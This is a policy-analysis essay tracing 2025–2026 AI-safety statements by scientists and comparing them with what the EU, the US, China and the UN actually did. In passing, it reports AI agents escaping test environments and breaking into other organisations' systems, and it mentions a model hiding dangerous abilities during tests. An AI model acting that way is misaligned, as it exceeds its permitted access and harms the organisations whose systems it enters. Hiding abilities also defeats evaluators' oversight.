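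Congress could protect the companies more fully while keeping some control. Under the Defense Production Act, competitors can make agreements that the government approves and supervises, and can use that approval as a defence in court. The government used this law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI would let officials attend the talks and end them if the companies began discussing prices.

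### October 2026: an international regulator

In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international AI regulator. If such a regulator required companies to slow down, they would not need to trust one another or risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to do so.

Regulators can have very different powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but if it finds a country cheating, it can only report the case to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The UN's aviation agency writes safety standards and leaves enforcement to its members, some of which restrict airlines from countries that fall short. The IDAIS proposals from Beijing and Venice resemble the aviation model. A regulator that could itself forbid a company to train a model would need much more authority than either agency has, which governments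 would have to grant by treaty.

The United States voted against a UN panel that can only write reports, so an international regulator with real power faces much stronger resistance. The aviation model is more realistic and can work without every country's consent if the countries with the biggest markets take part.

### Whether the demands and the signers changed

| Text | Addressed to | What the signers wanted | Who signed |
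|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers and states | Proof of safety, verifiable red lines, research on safe design | 32 invited scientists and policy experts |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | An agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 public figures and scientists, more than 70 organisations |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No one in particular | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 130,000 people by February 2026 |
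| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Mainly American politicians | The same prohibition, off-switches, legal accountability | A coalition from the American left and right |
| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | States, especially the US and China, and developers | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact, DNA screening | Invited scientists and policy experts |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | Tools for slowing automated AI research | 1,386 employees of AI companies |
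| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Governments | An international regulator | Some 400 scientists |

The demands became more specific mainly about who should act. The London signers singled out two countries, and the employees made one request of one government, so it will be clear whether that government grants or ignores it. In other respects, the demands did not become steadily more specific. The Beijing signers of 2024 had named five red lines. The Global Call named none, though it did set a deadline, which the Beijing statement lacked. According to IDAIS, the Beijing signers also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. None of the later texts in the table is known to include a comparable figure.

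Many of the same scientists signed throughout. Bengio and Hinton signed the Shanghai statement, the Global Call and the superintelligence statement within three months, so their signatures on the later texts add little new information. Participation changed more among the heads of AI companies. They signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign the proposed prohibition in 2025. In 2026, some of them signed a request that did not commit them to a particular course of action.

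Meta's participation changed the most. Its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but in 2026 Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So did Dawn Song, who had signed in Venice as a Berkeley professor and was now a vice-president at Meta. These signatures don't necessarily mean that anyone at the company changed their mind, since Zhao had come from OpenAI in 2025 and Song had been signing such statements since the first IDAIS meeting.

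## What governments did, compared with what the statements asked

By early December 2026 the European Union could fine the makers of advanced AI models and restrict their sales. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. But governments had not agreed on any red lines for frontier AI, and no international body could inspect a model.

### What governments can require of developers

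The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice also agree to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come close to the Beijing signers' idea of making market access depend on safety.

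Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, and these break-ins may become the Commission's first big case. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission cannot police a model in its developer's laboratory, where the break-ins began, although it can police the same model once customers use it.

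In the United States, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. The only stated purpose they found for the 30 days is to decide whether a model belongs among the "covered frontier models". If officials discovered during that time that a model could break into power stations, they could warn the developer and the power companies, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The Venice proposals would have required the developer to show that the model was safe before releasing it.

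The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The London signers had suggested similar cooperation among defenders six weeks earlier. But Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos shortly before both texts came out, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

China already regulates what AI services may produce. But Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China's requirements for the underlying models are only modest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers can publish.

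Some of the closest outside scrutiny of AI companies is voluntary. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The Venice signers had wanted auditors with this kind of access, but they wanted governments to require the audits, whereas these companies chose their own assessors. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot remove them.

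### Meetings from May to September 2026

Official US-China talks on AI stopped after the confused meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel recalled that past efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

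On 6 and 7 July, the UN's 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (help for countries that lack the staff, computers and institutions to use and govern AI). Most other groups put safety first. So scientists who sign statements about catastrophe are addressing governments that mostly want something else from AI diplomacy. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global system of governance, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

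Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In the translation that MIRI quotes, he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, knew of no earlier time when Xi had mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

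At the same conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. That aim is closer to the Manhattan signers' wish to spread the benefits of AI than to the Venice signers' wish for a body to set safety standards. Schaefer sees the organisation as a rival to Western-led ones and a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology. The United States has its own grouping, and in June 34 other countries joined it in a statement in favour of AI-driven growth.

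In September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy", report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. In 2023 he had warned that licences could leave dangerous power with a few companies. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

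American and Chinese officials were meeting often by then. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. American officials then announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met in Washington, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

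### Written agreements and spoken ones

Both governments put the agreement from Xi's visit to Washington in writing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two governments agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and on a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

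The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

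The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that conversation is much less documented. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI "under human control". Xi was giving his own view, not announcing a joint decision, and the account doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

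The rest comes mainly from later statements by American officials. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi talked about superintelligence without defining it.

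The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

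"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on a month earlier. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had publicly reached a narrower and much clearer agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If Bessent's version is accurate, it should eventually appear in that directive.

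Trump's own remarks about AI changed several times during the autumn.

- On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 24 September he resisted curbs on AI at the White House while Xi urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).
- On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
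- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.
- On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These remarks are roughly consistent if Trump accepts limits that the United States chooses for itself and rejects any that others could impose. But they may differ only because he was speaking to different audiences, so other governments have little reason to rely on any one of them.

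### The demands in December 2026

The table sets seven demands that recur in the statements against what exists.

| Demand | State in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The EU requires it for the most capable models. The United States and China have agreed on a channel but have not said what counts as an incident | EU AI Act; Berkowitz |
| Contingency plans | No joint plan. The American and Chinese armed forces intend to sign a memorandum on crisis communication | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
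| Safety cases | The US order rules out compulsory approval. The EU's voluntary code asks for a written justification | Tanner and colleagues; EU code of practice |
| Independent audits | The Commission can evaluate models. Outside assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation | The Next Web; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Verification research | The US-China agreement does not mention it. A Chinese state think tank has invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of testing models | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Tanner and colleagues |
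| Agreed red lines | No written agreement on frontier AI. Bessent reports a spoken one on military decisions | AsiaOne |
| International body | The UN panel can only report. The World AI Cooperation Organization is for cooperation on innovation | Tanner and colleagues |

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they are nowhere near one. Trump and Xi planned a fourth meeting that year, at a summit in the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But Trump had just rejected robust regulation, so he is unlikely to sign enforceable red lines there. The EU has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025, but the bans apply only in its own market and mostly cover what people do with AI, not what a frontier model might do by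 itself.

Governments made the most progress where one of them could act alone. The Commission could take powers over American models sold in Europe without US consent. Red lines and joint emergency plans require several governments to trust one another, and calls for them have produced almost nothing. Sheehan had expected this when he recommended "safety in parallel" before the Venice meeting.

### The American case against binding rules

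In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Trump has also said that beating China matters most in the AI race.

There are serious arguments for this position. A limit on training would hold back the leading country most, and the United States has far more computing power for AI than China. Enforcement could also be uneven, because journalists, courts and former employees would probably expose an American company that broke the rules, while a Chinese breach might stay secret. And the technology is changing so fast that rules written now could be badly wrong within a year.

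Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that American AI companies often name China as the reason they cannot slow down, when the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. Binding US rules could relieve some of that pressure, but the companies would still lose part of their lead over China.

If the main objection to an agreement is that nobody could tell whether China was keeping it, then distrust of China is also a reason to pay for verification research. Paying for it would not restrict any American company. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something very similar.

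China has its own reasons for suspicion. Kimmel cites a Chinese state-media article claiming that the United States had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The US government also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### How to tell whether a statement mattered

A policy can resemble an earlier statement that had no influence on it. To judge whether a statement did influence a policy, it helps to ask whether officials repeat the statement's wording, whether signers briefed those officials, whether the timing fits, and whether the officials would have adopted the policy anyway.

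Shared wording is good evidence that a statement influenced a speech only if the wording is unusual. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance of influence. A common phrase such as "human control" might have an 80 percent chance of appearing in the speech if the statement influenced it and a 60 percent chance if it didn't. Finding the phrase would raise the historian's estimate only to 36 percent. A rarer phrase such as "early-warning threshold" might have a 40 percent chance of appearing with influence and a 2 percent chance without it, so finding it would raise the estimate to about 90 percent.

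The hardest question is whether officials would have acted anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the statements. A private record, such as a minister's note crediting a signer's argument, would help answer it, but no such record is public for AI. Even for the Pugwash scientists, whom historians have studied for decades, there is only weak evidence that they changed Soviet policy.

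### Loss of control in Chinese official language

Xi's July speech shares its main subject with the IDAIS statements, and its terms "early warning" and "emergency response" resemble phrases in the Venice statement. But Chinese officials used such language before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, the Chinese ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". In the speech, which MIRI quotes, he called for warning and response mechanisms and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Yi Zeng, who briefed the Council at the same meeting, had already signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, so those texts could have had some influence.

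The change between editions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical roadmap from bodies under the country's internet regulator, is better evidence that IDAIS had an effect. The regulator published the first edition on 9 September 2024, too soon for the Venice statement to have influenced it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes that edition as very light on what Western researchers call AI safety. The second edition appeared a year later, seven weeks after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the Chinese texts that address loss of control. The timing is consistent with IDAIS having influenced the second edition, but many other developments in AI that year may also explain the change.

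The signers had access to officials. IDAIS scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Three signers, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework* for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Staff from state research institutes and large Chinese companies contributed to that work.

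Close contact makes it easier for the government to influence the experts too. Zeng and colleagues recommended a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, which Beijing had been proposing since October 2023. This agreement could mean that officials took the scientists' advice or that the scientists recommended what they knew officials wanted.

Xi's speech may also have other explanations. Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos three months earlier could have prompted it. OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' break-ins could not have, because it came four days after he spoke. Lu thinks the main change was that Chinese models were catching up with American ones. While Chinese models lagged, Chinese leaders could treat dangerous models as a distant and largely foreign problem. By early 2026, according to figures in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), people comparing anonymous answers would prefer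 the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55 percent of the time.

Lu suggests that statements may also have mattered because China is competing for customers abroad, which gives its leaders more to gain from showing that they share the worries of foreign audiences, such as the signers of the Global Call. On this reading, the signers only had to show Xi that people in other countries thought AI was dangerous, without persuading him that it was.

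Xi may not mean what safety researchers mean by "control". Arcesati notes that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The phrase "loss of control" (失控) is more specific, and Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. But an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, took human control to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. The speaker on ChinaTalk thinks the leadership has raised the subject without deciding on a position.

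The two meanings can lead to very different rules. A censor would consider a chatbot out of control if it accurately answered a question about a banned political subject, even though it did what its user asked. A model that hides a dangerous ability during tests could satisfy every censorship rule and still be what safety researchers fear most. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry.

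The scientists probably helped to keep loss of control on the Chinese agenda and gave officials some of the vocabulary for it, but there is no good evidence that they caused Xi to take it up.

### The US-China incident channel

The case that the statements influenced governments is weaker here. The Venice signers wanted national AI safety authorities to share information about incidents, and a channel for incidents has roughly the same purpose. But the Treasury secretary and a vice-premier, rather than safety authorities, led the talks and arranged the channel during trade negotiations, and neither government's account mentions scientists. Some Americans compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a much older model than anything in the AI statements.

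The negotiators did follow one piece of the Venice statement's advice by keeping safety apart from competition. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. China also took part, although American agencies had earlier that month accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. But diplomats often set aside disputes they cannot settle, even without scientists' advice.

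A near miss at sea may better explain the channel. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

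The talks in New York took place two days after the story appeared, and the agreement came out six days after the talks. Huxiu's commentary lists these dates together but acknowledges that neither government has connected the events. The story cannot have caused the talks because, according to Asia Times, Reuters had reported plans for them on 21 July. But the incident was months old, and some American officials must have known about it.

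A channel might have helped if the soldiers had boarded the ship. Washington could have quickly told Beijing that a software error was to blame and that no attack was under way. But the side at fault would have to know that AI had caused the mistake and be willing to admit it.

The summer's break-ins are another strong explanation. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar ones. Huxiu cites a British research centre that had counted 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August, 306 of them in July. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials will want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Officials could see that a hotline would help with this even if they had never read a consensus statement.

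The break-ins cannot explain the original decision to resume talks, which came earlier, in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* asks whether Anthropic's model was the cause, and the dates fit, since the company had revealed it in April. Each government also had political reasons to talk. Trump and Xi wanted a summit that produced results, and a dialogue is easy to announce. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead.

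The statements may still have had an indirect effect. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees China and the United States starting to agree that AI safety is important, and cites warnings by the heads of leading laboratories in both countries. Policy specialists at a July forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues also saw views converging, and partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, which describe many of the same risks. Such evidence may matter more to officials than a list of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in late July, added to the public pressure, but the two governments were already planning to talk by then.

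Still, the two governments would probably have agreed on a channel in 2026 even if nobody had signed a statement in Venice. How well the channel works depends on details they have yet to settle, such as who decides when an incident threatens national security and whether one side alone can set the threshold for reporting. Bengio had asked the Security Council that week for a common definition of an AI incident.
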